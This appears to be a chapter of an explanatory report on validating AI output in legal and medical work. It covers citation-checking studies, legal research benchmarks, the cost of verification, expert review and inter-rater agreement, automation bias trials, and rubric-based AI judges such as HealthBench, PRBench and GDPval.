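Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI can do this checking. They planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs, added AI-written case summaries, and gave AI agents access to legal databases and web search. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of the errors, but only 40.8 per cent of its warnings were right. Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 found 62.8 per cent of the errors, and 76.1 per cent of its warnings were right.

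The GPT-5 agent caught 83.2 per cent of misdescribed cases and 95.2 per cent of altered quotations, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Gaps in those databases also caused false alarms. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash reported as false 65.9 per cent of 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Half of the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. A carefully prepared brief would contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the warnings would be false.

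Liu and colleagues also gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from about 25 per cent with early models to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a brief with 20 citations would have a 74 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation, if the errors were independent. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so this result does not contradict Charlotin's view that models improved in 2026.

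### How accurate legal research tools are

Companies that sell legal research tools try to prevent such errors by having the model retrieve real documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and colleagues, 2024), an early Stanford study, tested tools of this kind on more than 200 questions. It counted as a hallucination any answer that contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of questions, and Westlaw's was fully accurate on only 42 per cent. These products have since changed, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

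Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a more favourable result in October 2025. In its *VLAIR*, lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 American legal research questions without knowing who had written them. The three specialist products scored 78 to 81 per cent for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80. Lawyers working without AI scored 71, according to the website Xira. Part of the gap may reflect style, since the lawyers wrote shorter answers that sometimes left out elements the markers wanted. The products scored an average of 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vals also lets companies withdraw before publication, which may make the field look stronger than it is.

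Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested two of those leaders on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58 per cent correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64 per cent correctly. Always answering yes would have scored 50 per cent. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

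STARA, a research tool developed at Stanford by a team that included some of the same researchers, scored 83 per cent. Many of its apparent errors were correct answers missing from the answer key, which came from a survey that takes government lawyers more than six months. For example, the lawyers had missed programmes in five states that help unemployed people start businesses. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92 per cent, but Afane and colleagues made these corrections only for STARA, so the higher score is not comparable with the other two scores.

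### A matching value and the rule behind it

An accuracy score counts right answers without showing how the model reached them. Feng (2026), in *GT-FENG*, defines a correct answer to a question about rules as

A = G(Q, J, T, D)

where A is the answer and G is the value that the applicable rule sets for quantity Q, in jurisdiction J, at time T, under legal definition D. The same number can be right in one state or year and wrong in another.

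Feng tested this on income limits for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025 as 41 per cent. That was Iowa's limit at the time, but it had also been Oklahoma's in 2018, and again in 2022 under a different way of counting income. The model could have confused the two states or used an old rule.

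We can't tell from the number alone which rule the model used, and Feng proves this in general. If two rules give the same value, the answer is the same whichever one the model used. A method based only on the question, the answer and the rulebook must therefore pick the same rule in both cases, and be wrong in one of them. Among answers that were wrong in the same way every time, 36 of Claude's 62 and 41 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 68 matched at least two rules.

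Feng's test covers wrong answers, but the reasoning also applies to right ones. If a model says that the supplier's customer has six years to sue, it is right for England, but it may have drawn on New York law, which also allows six years for contract claims. This does not harm a supplier who needs only the English period. But a firm may take the right answer as a sign that the tool is reliable on British law and then use it for Scotland, where the period is five years. The firm can ask the model to name the statute, which gives the lawyer a source to check, although the model may not have used that statute to reach its answer.

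### What claim-by-claim checking misses

A lawyer who starts from the model's claims may never look for what the model left out. Here it omitted section 2 of the 1977 Act, which forbids a business to limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The supplier's clause makes no exception for that liability. Checking only the model's statement about section 3, which is true, won't reveal the omission. The model also left out *St Albans v ICL* (1996), in which the courts refused to enforce a software supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance.

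Omissions are easier to find when the complete source is available. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a fact-by-fact method that points a human checker to omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony. The checker can compare the summary with the testimony, but no document lists everything a liability clause should cover. Before reading the draft, the lawyer can partly make up for this by writing down the exceptions and unfavourable cases she expects.

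A claim can also be true but barely relevant. The parties in *Watford* were experienced companies of equal bargaining power that had negotiated their contract, whereas the supplier's customer is a small business signing standard terms. The model's description of the ruling is correct, but the ruling offers the supplier much less protection than the note implies.

A model may have every relevant fact and still weigh them wrongly. The Act requires courts to consider the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. If the supplier has £5 million of cover and the customer could lose £2 million, a judge may well find a £240,000 cap too low. A model could state all three figures correctly and still conclude that the cap is safe. Counting confirmed claims doesn't help, because the supplier asked whether the cap is safe, and that claim remains unchecked. Hicks describes similar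 failures in tests of AI-written briefs by Harvey, a legal AI company. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch that.

### The duty to check

Lawyers are responsible for their work however they produce it, and the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies this principle to generative AI. Under the opinion, the degree of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted by Vaquill). The minimum is clearer for court filings. Lawyers have to read the cases they cite, says Carla Wale, who directs a university law library, in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In England, the High Court ruled in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it.

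Some courts have since written the duty into their rules. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring an AI certificate but decided against it.

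Using a reputable product does not excuse a lawyer's errors. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel, another federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. In June, a third appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. The new court rules apply mainly to citations in filings, so a lawyer who drafts a contract clause has only her general professional duties to guide her.

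### When checking uses up the gain

Using AI pays only if the whole job costs less with it than without it, including checking and the errors that checking misses. With every term in pounds, the condition is:

P + C₁ + q₁S < W + C₂ + q₂S

P is the cost of prompting, and W is the cost of doing the work unaided. C₁ and C₂ are the costs of checking with and without AI, and q₁ and q₂ are the corresponding probabilities that a serious error survives the check. S is the loss from such an error.

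Suppose a lawyer's time costs £200 an hour and a serious error in advice on the liability clause costs £20,000. She needs five hours to write the advice herself and one hour to check it, and 2 per cent of her finished work contains a serious error. With AI, she spends half an hour on prompting, and 20 per cent of the drafts contain a serious error. A thorough check catches 90 per cent of these errors, leaving them in 2 per cent of drafts, while a quick check catches 40 per cent, leaving them in 12 per cent.

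| | Writing or prompting | Checking | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | £1,000 | £200 | £400 | £1,600 |
| AI, thorough check in 3 hours | £100 | £600 | £400 | £1,100 |
| AI, thorough check in 6 hours | £100 | £1,200 | £400 | £1,700 |
| AI, quick check in half an hour | £100 | £100 | £2,400 | £2,600 |

AI saves £500 if a thorough check takes three hours, and nothing if it takes five and a half. The quick check takes the least time but is the most expensive choice. If an error cost only £1,000, as it might in an internal note, the quick check would be the cheapest, at £320 compared with £1,220 for unaided work.

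Joshua Yuvaraj, a legal scholar at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI's net value to lawyers will often be negligible because they have to check its output. That output has no dependable connection to reality, he reasons, and lawyers can't see how the model produced it. Their duties of honesty and their duties to the court therefore require them to verify it by hand. The more work AI produces for them, the more they have to verify, so in the inequality, C₁ rises until it cancels the saving on W.

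Some evidence supports him. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to verify. The economist Joshua Gans adds that users don't know in advance where AI will fail. In *How can we tell good AI from bad?* in The Straits Times, he compares using AI to crossing a river on planks, some of which are weak. Someone who can't tell which planks are weak may sensibly prefer to row across. Similarly, a lawyer who can't tell which claims are wrong has to check every one or do the work herself.

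One reply to Yuvaraj is that unaided work also needs checking and contains errors, as the lawyers' 71 per cent in the Vals test suggests. Another is that reading a case usually takes much less time than finding it, whereas *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes checking a translation as almost doing the work again. In a survey of state laws, a lawyer can quickly confirm the ten states on a model's list, but to confirm that the other forty have no such law she would have to search their statutes. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest where an omission would be serious, and weaker where the lawyer mainly needs help finding sources that she would read anyway.

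The saving also depends heavily on how many errors the lawyer catches. If she trusts a fluent draft too much and her three-hour check catches 80 per cent of the serious errors instead of 90, the expected loss doubles to £800 and the saving falls from £500 to £100.

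## Review by human experts

Claim-by-claim checking could not confirm that a court would enforce the supplier's cap, so the supplier's best option is to ask experienced lawyers whether the advice is sound. Expert review gives a process measure within days, but its value depends on what the reviewers can see and whether they have learned from experience to judge such answers.

### How to organise a review

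Suppose a law firm wants to know whether AI drafts of liability clauses are as good as its own lawyers' drafts. It collects 50 of each and hires two experienced contract lawyers to rate them.

The firm should hide from reviewers who wrote each draft, which researchers call *blinding*. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a human or an AI as the source biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments. Deleting the author's name may not be enough, because a model's usual layout or phrasing can identify it, so someone should put all the drafts into one format. The firm should also shuffle the drafts separately for each reviewer, since reviewers may become stricter or more tired as they go.

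Each reviewer then rates every draft alone and writes down reasons. If the two talked first, the more senior one might sway the other, and the second rating would add little. When they disagree, a third lawyer, who also doesn't know the author, reads the draft and both sets of reasons and decides, a step called *adjudication*. The firm should keep the original ratings, because the final verdicts don't show how often the reviewers disagreed.

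Reviewers need the client's facts and the law as it stood when the author wrote the draft. They should not know what happened afterwards, because knowing the outcome can bias their judgement of the draft, as Baron and Hershey found. The firm should decide in advance whether to give reviewers facts that the model never received, depending on what it wants to learn. If nobody told the model that the supplier has £5 million of insurance, reviewers who don't know this either can judge how well it reasoned from what it had. Reviewers who do know can judge whether the clause suits the client and whether the model should have asked about insurance.

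An expert review can also test the reviewers. Planting errors in a few drafts would show what share of errors each reviewer catches, and including the same draft twice would show whether a reviewer rates it the same both times.

### Measuring agreement between reviewers

Suppose each reviewer approves 80 of the 100 drafts, and they reach the same verdict on 80.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
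|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 70 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 10 |

Agreement of 80 per cent sounds high, but two people who each approved 80 per cent of drafts at random would also agree on most of them. They would both approve 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and both reject 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, for a total of 68 per cent. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

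Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. In this case it is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It is so low because, as the table shows, the second reviewer approved half of the 20 drafts that the first rejected. If the firm relied on a single reviewer to stop bad clauses, which clauses got through would depend heavily on which reviewer it had hired.

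Kappa also depends on how common approval is. If each reviewer approved half the drafts, the same 80 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. If each approved 95 per cent and they had no rejections in common, they would agree on 90 per cent of the drafts, but kappa would be slightly below zero. It therefore helps to publish the whole table alongside kappa.

Reviewers can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. For example, two lawyers who trained at the same firm may share a mistaken belief about what courts enforce.

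### A clinic study with four yardsticks

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) applied several kinds of review to the same AI-assisted work in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a study of 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. At each visit, a community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient and drafted a care plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. This gave the researchers an unassisted and an assisted plan for the same patient. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so neither plan affected the patient's care.

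After seeing the model's comments, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41 per cent of plans, the tests in 33 per cent and the prescriptions in 54 per cent. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits. The researchers used four yardsticks to find out whether it had:

- **Ratings by on-site physicians.** The physician who had examined the patient rated both plans, usually that evening or the next day, without knowing which was which. The physician looked for errors and estimated how much healthy life the patient would lose under each plan.
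- **Agreement with the physician's own plan.** The researchers counted diagnoses and prescriptions that appeared in one plan and not the other.
- **Laboratory tests.** Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, including many whom no clinician had planned to test.
- **Ratings by academic physicians.** Three physicians with four years of postgraduate training read the notes for 59 patients, with two of them rating each case. They saw the on-site physician's notes and the test results but never met the patients.

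A software fault initially put the unassisted plan first every time. The researchers excluded those visits from the on-site ratings, leaving 491 visits, 450 of them with complete ratings. Physicians were harsher on the plan they read first, which lowered its chance of being rated the less harmful of the two by 7.2 percentage points, more than twice the estimated benefit of AI assistance. Blinding was also imperfect. Physicians who guessed which plan was AI-assisted were right 58 per cent of the time, but adjusting for their guesses did not change the overall result.

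The table shows how AI assistance changed the ratings, in percentage points. The figures in brackets are approximate 95 per cent margins of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Measure | Academic physicians, 59 patients | On-site physicians, same 59 patients | On-site physicians, 450 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 (±8.6) | −3.6 (±9.4) | −0.9 (±3.1) |
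| Risk of short-term harm | −12.5 (±8.6) | −5.0 (±12.2) | −1.8 (±3.3) |
| Risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (±5.1) | −6.5 (±7.8) | −0.9 (±1.0) |
| Rated the less harmful plan | +25.4 (±12.9) | −7.1 (±23.3) | +2.8 (±6.5) |

The academic physicians saw a clear improvement, but the on-site physicians did not, even though they found errors in 64 per cent of the unassisted plans, which left plenty of room for improvement. In their assessment, the share of plans with missing medicines fell by 2.5 percentage points, but useless tests rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

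The assisted plans were hardly closer to the physicians' own. About 66 per cent of unassisted plans lacked something the physician had prescribed, and assistance reduced that share by 1.4 percentage points (±1.6).

The laboratory found 79 abnormal results. The unassisted plans had included the relevant test in 19 of those cases and the assisted plans in 20. Assistance removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added urine and anaemia tests, nearly all of which came back normal. It did not significantly reduce wrong treatment for the three conditions. The physicians' plans had included only 16 of the 79 relevant tests, mainly because the physicians too rarely tested for anaemia. So a plan that differs from the physician's is not always worse.

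In the World Bank's edition of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that AI support for such health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. The study tested a model available in early 2025 at two clinics, so a newer model might do better. The disagreement between the measures matters more for validation, because a hospital that had relied only on academics reading the notes would have reported a success.

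### Why the note readers saw an improvement

Abaluck and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had told the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease, but the sample feedback they published begins with advice to recheck and manage a reading of 163/107. The academic physicians thought such advice would help patients more than the on-site physicians thought it would.

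The academics may have been right, since their longer training may have taught them more about long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had met the patients, and may have doubted that a patient would keep taking the drugs or thought that blood pressure had little to do with the patient's complaint. The laboratory tests don't show who was right, because none of them concerned blood pressure. Finding out would require following these patients for years to see who had a stroke.

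Better record-keeping may also explain part of the gap. In the exit survey, all 18 health workers who answered the question said the model had improved their records. Reviewers may rate a care plan higher because the note is fuller and more consistent. Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewers reading notes can check whether a record is internally consistent, but can't see what the clinician failed to notice or write down. Two earlier studies of AI support in working clinics, one in Kenya, also judged quality from the records.

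The model's advice helped very little, and missing information was only a small part of the reason. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved slightly, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

Some of the gap could be due to chance, because with only 59 cases the two groups' margins of error overlap for every measure in the table. The researchers chose these cases because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans. Picking some cases for their badly rated unassisted plans may explain why the on-site physicians' ratings of errors and harm improved more in these cases than in the full sample. But none of these improvements was statistically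 significant, and the same physicians rated the unassisted plan as less harmful slightly more often than the assisted plan.

The two groups also often disagreed about individual plans. Agreement between the on-site physician and each of the two academics was hardly better than chance on whether a plan risked short-term harm (kappa 0.06 and 0.03) and higher on which plan was better (kappa 0.20 and 0.29).

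A law firm can do the same by having the second lawyer interview the supplier before reading the clause. She might learn that the customer's entire payroll depends on the software, a fact missing from both the request and the draft. This takes far more work than reading a draft, so the firm might do it for a random sample and compare the results with those of ordinary reviews.

### Whether experts have learned to judge

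Even a reviewer with all the facts may not know which clauses would hold up in court, because most of the clauses they wrote in the past were never tested there. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was impressive. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting professional intuition.

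To develop expertise, people need an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs reliably related to what happens next. They also need long practice with fast, unambiguous feedback to learn those cues. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus among researchers that expertise develops only under conditions like these. Nurses in neonatal intensive care work under both conditions. Some can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, and they soon find out whether they were right.

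The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is prompt and accurate and *wicked* if its feedback misleads. His example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check but did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Similarly, if a board puts its best managers into the markets a strategy adviser recommends, those markets may do well because of the managers, and she will grow more confident in her ability to pick markets.

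Professionals usually get fast feedback on one part of their work and slow feedback on another.

| Reviewer | Learns within weeks or months | Learns after years, if ever |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyer | Whether the other side accepts a clause | Whether a court enforces it |
| Physician | Whether blood pressure falls | Whether treatment prevented a stroke |
| Strategy adviser | Whether the board accepts a memo | Whether the new market pays |

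Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* when the same person is skilled at some tasks and unskilled at related ones. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among accountants and insurance analysts and poor performance among stockbrokers and court judges. Physicians appeared in both groups. Similarly, a strategy adviser may become very good at recognising memos that boards like, and rate an AI memo highly because a board would like it.

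Reviewers can't reliably tell where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor guide, because people feel sure when the information they have is consistent, even if it is flimsy. A polished AI memo is usually consistent, so it can make reviewers confident even when its support is weak. Choosing reviewers by reputation doesn't solve the problem, since the colleagues who judge them may have learned from the same poor feedback.

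Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, published in 2005, found that highly educated and experienced experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it. They blame the task more than the experts, because they argue that history on that scale is too complex to predict. Sales of payroll software in Poland are probably easier to forecast, since firms must pay their staff every month under known rules. But a forecast for the eighth year also depends on competitors and exchange rates, which may be no more predictable than politics.

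Lawyers and physicians can partly answer this objection, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a reviewer can also reason from other people's results. The SPRINT trial showed in thousands of people that a stricter blood-pressure target prevents serious cardiovascular events, so a physician doesn't have to learn this from her own patients. A lawyer can read judgments on caps like the supplier's. A review deserves more trust when the reviewer can point to such evidence than when she relies on a feeling that an answer is right. Strategy advisers have much less evidence of this kind, because every market entry is different.

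### Errors that experts can recognise

Experts may be able to recognise a bad answer even when they can't say which of two good ones is better. A lawyer can see that a clause contradicts the next page or cites a repealed statute without predicting how a court would rule. Kahneman and Klein accept that experts are often good at noticing when something doesn't fit a familiar pattern, but poor at telling which of their own intuitions are sound.

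Studies of AI answers offer some support for this. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. All ten raised incorrect answers as a problem before anyone prompted them to look for particular kinds of error. This shows that they noticed some errors, but not what share they missed.

The Nigerian ratings fit the same pattern. The on-site and academic physicians agreed most on which plans would cause a severe loss of healthy life, with kappas of 0.35 and 0.55. A firm could therefore rely more on a reviewer's finding that a clause is unusable than on a score of seven or eight out of ten.

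Reviewers can also search for errors with Klein's *premortem*, in which members of a project team imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method because it reduces overconfidence and brings out doubts that people would otherwise keep to themselves. Reviewers of the Polish memo might write that the local tax rules changed or that accountants refused to switch software. The board can investigate these objections before it votes.

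Reviewers find it harder to recognise a bad answer when it looks like a good one. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4.1's judgment read almost exactly like a professional legal document, but every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The models often cited statutes that did not exist or applied real ones to the wrong points. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer who judged those texts by their style would have passed them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

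### Deference to AI advice

The reviewers in the law firm's test don't know which drafts came from AI. In everyday work, a lawyer or physician knows that the advice came from a model and may give it too much weight. This tendency, called *automation bias*, can lead people to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook something because it was missing from the system's output.

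A trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Forty-four physicians with 20 hours of training in using AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. After statistical adjustment, those physicians scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7 points).

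Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even very experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, and a system in clinical use might be wrong much less often.

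One safeguard against false reliance is to have reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this procedure with 46 dermatology physicians. Each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI answer with citations and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

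Citations made a large difference. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Some physicians may have been persuaded by the answer itself and then read the citation generously. Still, a reviewer who checks citations, as the lawyer did in the previous section, can evidently end up with misplaced confidence.

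The Nigerian health workers also drafted their own plans first, and filtered the model's advice poorly. They followed 37 per cent of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34 per cent of those that would have moved them further away. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the suggestions, so these figures depend partly on an AI judge.

Explanations from the AI do not reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when the system showed visual explanations. Warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light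 rating for each case, based on the average of three other models' assessments. They scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The warnings can work only if the other models detect the error, and models that have the same weakness may all rate the same wrong answer green.

Deference does less harm when the AI is rarely wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance, and the AI was wrong in 120. Pathologists went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 32 cases and from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians had copied the AI's assessments into their notes.

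A pathologist can compare an AI's diagnosis with the tissue sample, but a supplier's lawyer reviewing a liability clause cannot similarly check whether a court will enforce it. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an AI more as its answer becomes harder to check independently. The lawyer is therefore most likely to defer to the AI on whether the clause is enforceable.

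## Scoring rubrics and AI judges

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that experts write for one task, setting out what a good answer should contain. Experts who review answers themselves have to assess each one afresh, but once they have written a rubric, an AI judge can use it to mark thousands of answers to that task. The supplier's lawyer gains little from this because her clause is a new task and would need a new rubric. Rubrics are more useful to developers, who can set the same tasks for every new model.

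### How to calculate a rubric score

Suppose a 58-year-old man has blood pressure readings of about 160/100 and no other known illness. Physicians write six criteria for his care plan. Five describe things the plan should contain and carry positive weights. The sixth describes a fault and carries a negative weight. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

s = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₆m₆) ÷ W

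Here w is the weight of a criterion, m is 1 if the plan meets it and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights, which is 30 in this case.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribes a suitable first drug at a safe dose | +10 | Met | Met |
| Confirms the diagnosis with readings taken at home | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Checks kidney function before treatment | +6 | Met | Met |
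| Sets a follow-up visit within a month | +5 | Met | Met |
| Gives specific advice on salt and exercise | +3 | Met | Met |
| Orders a test that his condition does not call for | −6 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% | 24 ÷ 30 = 80% |

Plan B loses points on the last criterion because it orders a heart scan the man doesn't need. Plan A might put him on drugs for life when his blood pressure is high only at the clinic. The two plans score the same because the physicians gave both faults a weight of six. If they had set the penalty for the scan at three, Plan B would have scored higher, at 90 per cent. The physicians chose these weights by judgement, without data on how much harm each fault does.

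### HealthBench, PRBench and GDPval

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in May 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each reply meets them. In OpenAI's own check, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Physicians who wrote replies without AI help scored far below the models. Physicians don't normally write chatbot-style replies, so the score probably measures other things as well as medical skill.

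HealthBench became a template for other professions. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied its method to 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks had a law degree, a master's degree, a finance qualification or at least six years' experience. They based the tasks on questions that they or their clients had faced, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate and which market to launch in. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to +10. Each criterion should cover one point and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it.

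Independent experts accepted 93.9 per cent of the criteria as valid. Tasks have almost 18 criteria on average, so about one per task is disputed. The best models scored about 50 per cent overall and less than 40 per cent on the harder half of the tasks. Those scores date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. Web search lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because they relied on their sources instead of giving a coherent answer. A lawyer might still prefer an answer with sources she can check.

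Two smaller tests cover business advice. ProfBench has 80 tasks, including some in consulting, and APEX has 200 in consulting, finance, law and medicine.

In OpenAI's GDPval (2025), professionals choose which piece of work they prefer instead of scoring it against a rubric. Experienced practitioners in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, supplied real tasks and their own finished work. Other members of the same occupation then compared that work with a model's without knowing which was which. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which they judged its work to be as good or better. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at just under half, and did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A model's preference score can therefore rise because its documents look better.

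| | HealthBench | PRBench | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 health conversations | 1,100 in law and finance | 1,320 in 44 occupations |
| Experts | 262 physicians | 182 professionals | Practitioners with 14 years' experience on average |
| Grading | AI judge marks 48,562 criteria | AI judge marks 19,356 criteria | Professionals compare unlabelled work |
| Agreement | Judge and physicians about as close as two physicians | Kappa 0.60 between judge and expert, 0.59 between experts | 71% between professionals, 66% between an AI grader and professionals |
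| Reported score | 67%, GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50% in law, 51% in finance (November 2025) | 83% wins or ties, GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |

The scores in the last row measure different things, so they don't show that models are better at general office work than at law. A GDPval score of 83 per cent means graders seldom preferred the human's work, though both pieces may have been poor. On PRBench, 50 per cent means an answer earned half the available points, and nobody has established how many a competent lawyer would earn.

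### Whether AI judges mark as experts do

The agreement figures for PRBench come from 101 tasks, on which two experts and several AI judges each marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met the criteria. The cheapest suitable judge, o4-mini, agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other, so Akyürek and colleagues used it for the full test. A kappa of 0.59 means that the experts often disagreed, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective.

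Agreement can be much higher when the judge only has to compare an answer with a known solution. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) tests AI agents on cases from general practice. Two senior physicians and GPT-5.4 used the same rubric to score 200 diagnoses and treatment plans against the correct ones. The average kappa between GPT-5.4 and the physicians was 0.92 for diagnoses and 0.89 for treatment. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rescore the work of three leading models. The scores barely changed, and the ranking stayed the same.

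An AI judge did far worse at marking the Polish exam that all the models failed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models each write a judgment in a public procurement dispute under exam conditions. The official examining committee of the National Board of Appeal marked the scripts. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the scripts, a correct legal analysis and eight criteria drawn from the committee's marking scheme.

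| | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: AI judge | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee | Claude 4 Sonnet: AI judge | Bielik: committee | Bielik: AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 15 | 10 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Flow of the logic (10) | 7 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
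| Language and style (10) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
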